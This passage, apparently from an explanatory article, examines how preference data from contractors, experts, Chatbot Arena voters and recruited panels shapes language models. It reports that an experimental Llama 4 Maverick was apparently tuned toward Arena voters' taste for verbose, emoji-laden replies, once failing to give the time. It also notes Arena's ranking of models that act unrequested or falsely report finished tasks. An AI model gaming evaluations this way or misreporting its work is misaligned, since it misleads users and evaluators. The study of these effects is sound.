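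In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the replies themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive replies. They also thought cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

Perceived assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all replies. This doesn't prove that raters reward confidence for its own sake, since better replies may also seem more confident. The pattern of missed errors is stronger evidence, because the researchers had a separate estimate of the truth for errors.

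A reward model can pick up the same weakness. Anthropic's researchers used theirs to score two replies about American presidential elections. One admitted ignorance, and the other was a polished explanation with mistakes in it, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The polished explanation scored much higher. The researchers had written both replies by hand, so neither looked much like the model's training data.

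The Prolific workers had no training and could choose their own criteria for the overall scores. Raters left to themselves seem to trust a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues expect that precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable raters would reduce the problem somewhat. InstructGPT's cannonball answer suggests that instructions can also overcorrect it, because contractors told to value humility may reward needless hedging.

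### Ratings and rankings disagree

The form of the question can change which of two replies people prefer. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) recruited 26 Mechanical Turk workers at $18 an hour. Thirteen rated single replies from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared the same replies in pairs. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgment. They then checked whether the reply with the higher rating also won the direct comparison.

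The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these differences were minor. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when two replies are about equally good. The methods picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of the 41.5% where both picked a winner.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth worker's rankings agreed with the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even though everyone used the same method. But the workers' explanations suggest that the method also affected their judgments. For one pair of replies, the workers who compared them liked one for being dense with information and found the other dull. The workers who rated the replies separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

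The choice between ratings and rankings also affects which model seems best. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from GPT-3.5 to train one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, then had each pick the best of 64 replies. When people judged the results by ranking, the ranking-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the ranking-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5. A developer who uses the same format to collect feedback and to evaluate the model may therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

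### Did contractors teach chatbots to say "delve"?

After ChatGPT's release, researchers noticed a sudden rise in certain words in scientific writing, especially "delve". One popular explanation, which the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern discussed in 2024, is that AI companies outsource rating to African countries where such words are more common in everyday English. Under this explanation, the raters rewarded replies that sounded normal to them.

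Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested part of this explanation. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts from 2020. One version had been trained on human preferences and the other had not. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the other. It had also received other training, such as in following instructions, so the comparison alone doesn't show that human feedback was responsible.

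They then created 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one abstract had many more of the overused words. To approximate the workforce that AI companies often hire, they recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After the researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 judgments remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

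In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.1. Juzek and Ward argue that training can turn such a slight preference into a strong tendency because the preference recurs throughout training.

The evidence for even this slight preference is weaker than it looks, because the main statistical test treats all 4,039 judgments as independent, although each participant made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. It also gives 52.4%, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50%.

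The experiment also can't show that regional English is the cause, because, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge, it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Age may be the cause instead, since raters tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Or perhaps people who skim an unfamiliar text take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

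The participants also did not judge "delve" itself. The researchers had removed it, along with other words, because many people now associate them with AI. In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants tended to prefer the version without the word in the "delve" examples. That preference may reflect a backlash, so it is weak evidence about raters who worked before the word became famous.

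The available evidence about early raters gives the regional theory little support. Among the 19 OpenAI contractors for InstructGPT who answered a survey about their background, the largest groups were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American, and the only African nationality was Zimbabwean, at 5%. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers were based in the United States. OpenAI may have used a very different workforce for later models, but the theory remains unproven without records of who labeled what.

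### From crowdworkers to credentialed experts

Much of the paid work has since moved to people with professional qualifications. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who also have full-time jobs. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that some start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

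Mercor, one of the largest companies in this business, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Demand for experts grew because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

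Pay varies widely between companies. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents. The median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

Experts who write a checklist for judging replies state the reasons that crowdworkers leave out when they simply pick the better of two. The checklist can then be applied to many replies. The resulting preference data may reflect the norms of a profession instead of the tastes of a crowd, but it omits whatever the experts can't put into words.

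The incentives have changed less. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of her content marketing work. She had to install monitoring software, and supervisors called the company whose model she was training only "the client". She wrote ideal answers to sample questions and long lists of criteria for judging them, but the project was paused after two days and then canceled. Her next assignment was closer to the old kind of rating. She graded a chatbot's conversations with people who seemed to be practicing their English in Malaysia and Vietnam, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

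## Anonymous voters on Chatbot Arena, from 2023

Chatbot Arena is a free public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Nobody hires, screens or instructs its raters, who are visitors trying out chatbots. They type whatever they like, compare two answers and vote for the better one. The site's makers wanted the votes to rank models, but each vote is also a preference record.

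The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Three months after its launch, it had collected about 53,000 votes. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. These votes include comparisons of images, videos and web pages as well as text.

Arena is now also a business. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena has sold evaluations based on its users' feedback since September 2025. The buyers include AI developers, so Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks.

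### From votes to a ranking

After a visitor types a prompt, two models answer side by side under the names Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before pressing a button to pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The models' real names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it would be hard to get so many different people to apply the same grading scale. They also filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer.

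Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each response. Its published scores follow the chess rating convention, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

### Who the voters are

Arena's public voting log contains no information on voters' age, nationality or occupation. Researchers have to use IP addresses as a stand-in for people, although an office may share one address and one person may use several. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had counted about 90,000 users, compared with 143 raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang's team expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

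Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked voters across 1.8 million comparisons, which Arena calls battles, from May 2023 to August 2024. The study concentrated on models whose versions never changed. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on pairs of these models.

The voters became harder to please. In 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Chen and colleagues attribute the trend to better models raising people's expectations of all models. They looked for other causes, such as harder prompts and changes to the website, but the ones they could measure didn't account for it.

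A feedback source's norms can therefore shift within months, even when nobody issues new instructions. Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner. This is reassuring for anyone training a reward model on Arena's choices, since the model learns from which response won. But a developer who treated "both are bad" as a fixed standard of poor quality would be mixing standards from different months.

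### Real questions and blind votes

In a 2025 introduction to its site, Arena argued that unpaid voters take part out of genuine interest and that some are experts whom labeling firms could never hire. It also said that voters judge answers to their own questions, and that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare for a fixed test.

Arena has some advantages over the older sources. Its voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which Reddit voters usually don't, and they can't see earlier votes as Reddit voters can. They also have no client, whereas a contractor may try to guess what the client wants. The comparison is blind, so a famous name can't sway them. The prompts are also varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of the total.

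To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge a sample of battles without knowing which models had written the answers. The students checked facts with search engines and took three to five minutes on each battle. Ordinary voters agreed with a given student 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the models. Two students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

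This is good evidence that the votes aren't random, but the test was fairly easy because every battle in the sample paired GPT-4-Turbo with a considerably weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even so, the voters picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B less often than the students did, 81% of the time compared with 87% to 89%. Agreement would probably be lower between two models of similar ability, where the choice may depend on an error that only a careful reader would notice.

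### What Arena's voters reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured which traits go with winning in 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. They had an AI annotator mark which of two responses showed more of a trait, such as confidence, and compared its marks with the votes. Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{strength} = \text{relevance} \times (2p - 1)$$

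Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait, and $p$ is the share of those pairs in which the voter chose that response. If one response is wordier in 80% of pairs, and voters choose the wordier response in 60% of those, wordiness has a strength of 0.16.

On Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, and confident statements 0.10. Conciseness had a strength of −0.09, and admitting limitations or uncertainty −0.05. These are correlations, and the annotator's judgment of correctness may itself favor long, confident answers.

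Other annotators share the anonymous voters' preference for longer responses. Findeis and colleagues also analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same responses. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among the experts and 0.37 among the non-experts. These figures are higher than Arena's, but the two datasets contain different responses, so the gap doesn't prove that MultiPref's annotators care more about length. Still, the figures make it hard to attribute the preference to Arena's lack of pay or instructions.

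### Correcting the ranking for style

By 2024 the site's makers had noticed that some models ranked suspiciously high. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, was ahead of Claude models that many people found better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research organization that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that part of a win can count toward style instead of the model's score:

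$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores net of style, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the scores and weights together from all the votes. The first version covered length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative:

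$$z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

where $f_{k,A}$ might be the number of tokens in A's answer. Before normalization, 40 tokens against 20 gives a difference of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but readers would hardly notice it in the longer answers.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had a weight of about 0.03 or less. A normalized length difference of 1 therefore gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning if the two models are otherwise equal. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

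The corrected scores changed the ranking for all prompts and for a subset of hard ones:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

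LMSYS acknowledges that a model that works through a math problem step by step, for example, writes more and is also more likely to get it right. The regression may therefore attribute to length some wins that came from better reasoning. LMSYS planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of reasoning.

Style control changes the scores that Arena computes from the votes but not the votes themselves, so a reward model trained on the raw votes can still learn to prefer longer responses.

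In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emojis and tone. An AI model sorted chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With length and formatting in the same regression, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, a neutral tone −0.026 and a negative tone −0.043. Emojis had a weight of almost zero. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238.

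The advantage looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates are not adjusted for the length of the replies or which models wrote them, so cheerfulness may not explain all of the advantage.

Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects that visitors had requested these replies with prompts like "Roast me." When Arena added tone and emojis to its ranking formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

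### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on April 5, 2025. At about the same time, Arena had a different version, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and users soon noticed that the two behaved differently.

Findeis and colleagues could no longer query the Arena version, so they used replies that the site had published. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had the AI annotator compare each pair of replies. Strength here measures how reliably a trait distinguishes the Arena version from the public one. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), and was more enthusiastic (0.95). More formal language had a strength of −0.37, meaning the Arena version was usually less formal where the two differed. It also followed requested output formats somewhat less strictly (−0.14).

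A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. In the 2024 votes, verbosity had a strength of only 0.16. A mild preference among voters can thus become an almost constant trait of a model whose developer has adapted it to them. We can't tell from the comparison how Meta produced the experimental version, but its length and formatting differ in the direction that Arena voters favor.

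Surge AI, a company that sells the work of paid annotators, says that Meta tuned the experimental version specifically to do well on Arena. According to Surge AI, when someone asked it for the time, it replied with bold text, emojis and a bulleted list of options, but did not give the time.

### Private tests and shares of the data

Later that month, researchers from Cohere and several universities published a broader criticism of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They examined about 2 million battles and 243 models. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because its models compete on Arena. The study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that one of their models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals.

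Singh and colleagues found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such versions in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because each measured score contains some luck. For $N$ versions with measured scores $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$,

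$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

To show this on the real site, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points by luck, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in. It dismissed a claimed gain of 100 points or more because the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

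Arena is probably right that luck alone can't add 100 points. If the margins of error in the Cohere test are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, and more votes would shrink that error. But developers' test versions aren't identical. If one version is chattier and voters like that, its higher score will last even with more votes. Arena sees this as a benefit, since the site is helping developers find their best models. In the Maverick case, it would have helped a developer find the model that suited Arena's voters best, which may not be the best one for everyone else.

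The second dispute concerns who receives the prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the critics had left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public. Singh and colleagues had counted those models separately, at 29.7%. Adding the 8.9% gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mainly disagree about which models count as open.

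They also differ over whether unequal exposure is fair. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows new and highly ranked models more often because visitors want to try them and because this settles the ranking sooner. As a result, a dataset drawn from Arena contains many more comparisons involving some companies' models than others'.

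Singh and colleagues then tested what a developer could gain from the data. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of training examples, keeping the amount of training the same. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model. That objection is fair, though ArenaHard's rankings closely match those from human votes. The difference in gains between ArenaHard and the other tasks suggests that the models learned something specific to Arena's prompts and preferred answers.

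Arena rejected the charge of favoritism. It said any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It promised to state this rule explicitly and to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

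### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI criticizes the voters' judgment. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer put one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, and the losing answer had the right one. Surge argues that unpaid visitors skim for two seconds and pick whichever answer looks more impressive.

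Surge's business depends on companies paying for more careful judgments, so it has a reason to find the free ones worthless. Its 52% disagreement rate is also surprisingly high. If every vote were a choice between two answers, an auditor choosing at random would disagree with about half of them. Arena's voters would then have done no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 73% to 83% agreement that Chiang and colleagues found.

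Ties may explain part of the difference, since a voter who declares a tie disagrees with any auditor who picks a winner. Surge's sample may also have contained closer contests than those the Berkeley students judged. And an auditor who puts accuracy first will disagree with many voters who wanted a clear or entertaining answer. The two examples are plain errors, but they can't show how many of the other disagreements were matters of taste.

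Arena's makers hold the opposite view of payment. They believe people judge better when they are curious about the answer. Neither side has published a test in which paid and unpaid raters judge the same Arena battles under the same conditions.

Surge also says that Arena has no quality control, but Chiang and colleagues had tested a way to detect suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 who had typed nonsense or repeated the same prompt, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 offenders. Such a check can catch some spammers but not an honest voter who believes the wrong answer about cake pans, because many other honest voters would make the same mistake.

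Arena has since added measures other than general preference. In October 2026 it introduced an alignment ranking, which according to IT之家 covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report finishing a task.

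## Participants recruited to state their own values, from 2024

Since 2024, several research teams have published preference data from people recruited from varied backgrounds. These participants give their own opinions instead of applying a client's standard, as contractors do. The teams also record who gave each answer, whereas Arena's voters remain anonymous. They want to measure the disagreement between raters, much of which a company with a rubric would treat as error.

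### A profile behind every score

In an early example, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. The participants were born in 75 countries. Two of the samples roughly match the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and the team set quotas elsewhere so that no region would dominate.

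Before seeing any replies, participants filled in a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They also described their values in their own words, wrote a short set of rules for how an AI model should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity.

Most participants then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two on something controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message. Participants, who were not told what made a reply good, scored each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies per turn.

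A slider records both which reply a participant prefers and by how much. Scores of 90 and 85 produce the same winner as scores of 90 and 10, but the first pair is much closer. Each score also has an ID that links it to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can see the rater's background. Few other datasets offer this, and *PRISM-X* (2026) still relies on PRISM to study personalized models, even though PRISM's replies come from 2023 models.

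### Who disagrees with whom

In the survey, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on the importance of value alignment, which they rated 54 on average. Their survey answers correlated only weakly with the ratings they gave the same qualities after real conversations. At least on this task, asking people what they value in general is therefore a poor substitute for observing their choices.

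Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they asked about. Older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But when Kirk and colleagues grouped nearly identical prompts, the people who wrote the prompts in 84% of the groups were at least about as diverse as a random sample of participants.

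In 40 cases, two or more participants typed the same message and received the same reply. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35 points apart on average. Three people who asked whether God exists got the one-word answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17. Even a plain offer of help in reply to "hello" got scores from 21 to 100. Kirk and colleagues can't tell how much of this variation comes from different preferences and how much from different habits with the slider, since one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 90.

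Some participants scored identical replies, usually from two closely related models, which allowed a check on noise. These scores differed by only about 6 points on average. But participants usually had both copies on screen at once, so their scores might have differed more if they had rated the copies a week apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases from a search of PRISM for larger inconsistencies. In each case, one person scored identical replies from the same model 15 to 90 points apart. The search ignored smaller gaps, so it can't show how common such inconsistency is.

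Groups of participants also ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among American participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants also varied widely.

Kirk and colleagues then asked what would happen if a small group picked one model for everyone. They drew groups from the American sample, took each group's favorite model, and checked how other participants had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the other participants had rated low. Compared with a representative group's picks, the models picked by groups of 100 white participants suited the whole population better but non-white participants worse.

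No single model could have satisfied most people. When the most popular model in the American sample appeared with three other models picked at random, participants chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### Replies too alike to reveal values

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers at Meta tested whether ordinary replies vary enough for people's choices to reveal their values. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

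The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four replies. For most prompts, two replies leaned toward opposite ends of one scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, then placed people and models on the same scales.

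People's preferences spread widely over both scales, while the models' English answers clustered at the secular-rational and self-expression ends. The researchers estimate that the models' answers match only 41% of people's preferences. The spread looked similar in all five countries, so nationality explained little of it.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. It leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, because that answer usually gave one end of a scale an extra option. Americans chose it 61% of the time, and Indians, who chose it least, 35%. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, so a typical American had five or six counted choices, or about three per scale. With so few, someone who picked at random could easily appear traditional or secular.

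The lack of variety in the models' replies is a separate finding that doesn't depend on this estimate. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. If each answer has the same chance $q$ of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one among $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If four answers give 15%, $q$ is about 4%. Reaching 60% would take about 23 answers, far too many for a rater to compare carefully.

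Meta's researchers reached 60% with four answers by asking a model to write all four together, so it could avoid repetition, and to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then tested how this affects training, using PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate replies. GPT-4o labeled the reply that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained models on those labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original model, with 50% meaning no change. The results are for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization.

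| Value | Ordinary replies from one model | PRISM's replies from 21 models | Deliberately varied replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The varied replies from one model beat the replies from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four values, four training methods and two model sizes. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from each set of replies but doesn't test whether people would like the outcome.

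### Community Alignment's raters

Meta used this result to build the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply. In later turns, all four replies were deliberately varied.

Raters began with prompts that Meta supplied and then wrote their own. Meta instructed them, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." It also told them to disregard news articles and social media trends.

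In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. In PRISM, participants judged the same replies only when they typed the same message by chance. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), only PRISM records raters' religion, and only Community Alignment records their politics.

Meta's researchers found it difficult to recruit a broad panel. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. Everyone had to know some English, partly because auditors needed to read their explanations. The researchers chose 2,215 of the 3,603 raters as a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education. PRISM has similar gaps. Its participants are disproportionately white, Western and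 educated, and 94% of those from the Middle East are from Israel.

### HUMAINE: age and ties

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a recruited panel to rank models, whereas Arena uses its visitors. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that recruited participants are better than anonymous ones. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people from the United States and Britain and divided them into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics.

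Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie in five categories: task performance and reasoning; communication style; smoothness of interaction; trust, ethics and safety; and overall preference. The team used an AI model to detect low-effort participation and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants.

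To rank the 28 models, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties and the rater's background:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here $\eta$ is model A's advantage for a particular rater. It combines the general gap in skill with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. $\nu$ measures how readily people declare a tie on a given question. When two models are evenly matched, $\eta$ is zero, and the chance of a tie is 10% if $\nu$ is 0.22 and 65% if $\nu$ is 3.7.

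Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older participants.

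These differences may partly reflect what people talked about, since participants chose their own topics and PRISM's older and younger participants favored different ones. Many of the lower-ranked models also had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move a model several places in the ranking.

Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may seldom involve safety. The second explanation is plausible, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included sports and cooking.

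Participants found communication style much easier to judge, with ties staying between 17% and 20% in every age group. Ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest. The two headline figures imply that in at least 55% of comparisons, participants chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in trust. A dataset that kept only the overall choice would therefore contain very little information about trust.

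### The norms of a recruited panel

Inviting people to discuss their values affects the data. In PRISM, participants asked more about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict when the instructions called for controversy, and more about recipes and travel when they could discuss anything. Zephyr 7B ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. The same people took part in both, so their backgrounds can't explain the change in rankings. But they asked different questions, so it's unclear whether they also judged the answers by a different standard.

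Participants may also want to make a good impression. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) defines a socially desirable answer as one that makes the respondent look, for example, tolerant, compassionate or fair-minded. On a divisive subject, a reply that treats each side fairly would be a safe choice. The PRISM, Community Alignment and HUMAINE papers don't report testing whether participants chose replies to make a good impression, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of study.

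Most of that evidence is reassuring. In *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, Bischof, Allinger and colleagues tried to make respondents in the United States and Denmark feel observed. Some of their methods failed, and others worked but did not change the answers most likely to be affected. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some of their more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis and found no sign that they adjusted their answers to fit it. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) got the same result with 2,254 people on Prolific, which also supplied the participants for PRISM and HUMAINE.

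Other researchers are more worried. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence, calls social desirability bias a pervasive threat to survey data and warns that attempts to reduce it can make a question seem more sensitive. Clifford and Jerit (2015) suggest that warnings to pay attention may add to the pressure to give desirable answers, especially among highly educated people. This concern is relevant to Community Alignment because Meta tested its raters' attention and removed more than 350 people for poor work. In the American sample, 77% of raters had completed post-secondary education.

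None of these experiments asked people to choose between chatbot replies. Two features of Community Alignment could have a stronger effect, though this is conjecture. One is that its instructions reminded raters that their input would help shape AI-generated content. Some raters may therefore have tried to teach the model, as in the findings that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite. They might have picked the reply they thought a chatbot should give everyone over the one they wanted themselves.

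Auditors also graded some of the raters' written explanations. "It covers both sides" is easier to defend to an auditor than "it agrees with me", so having to explain their choices could lead raters to favor balanced replies. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the 44% of comparisons that come with an explanation to those that don't.

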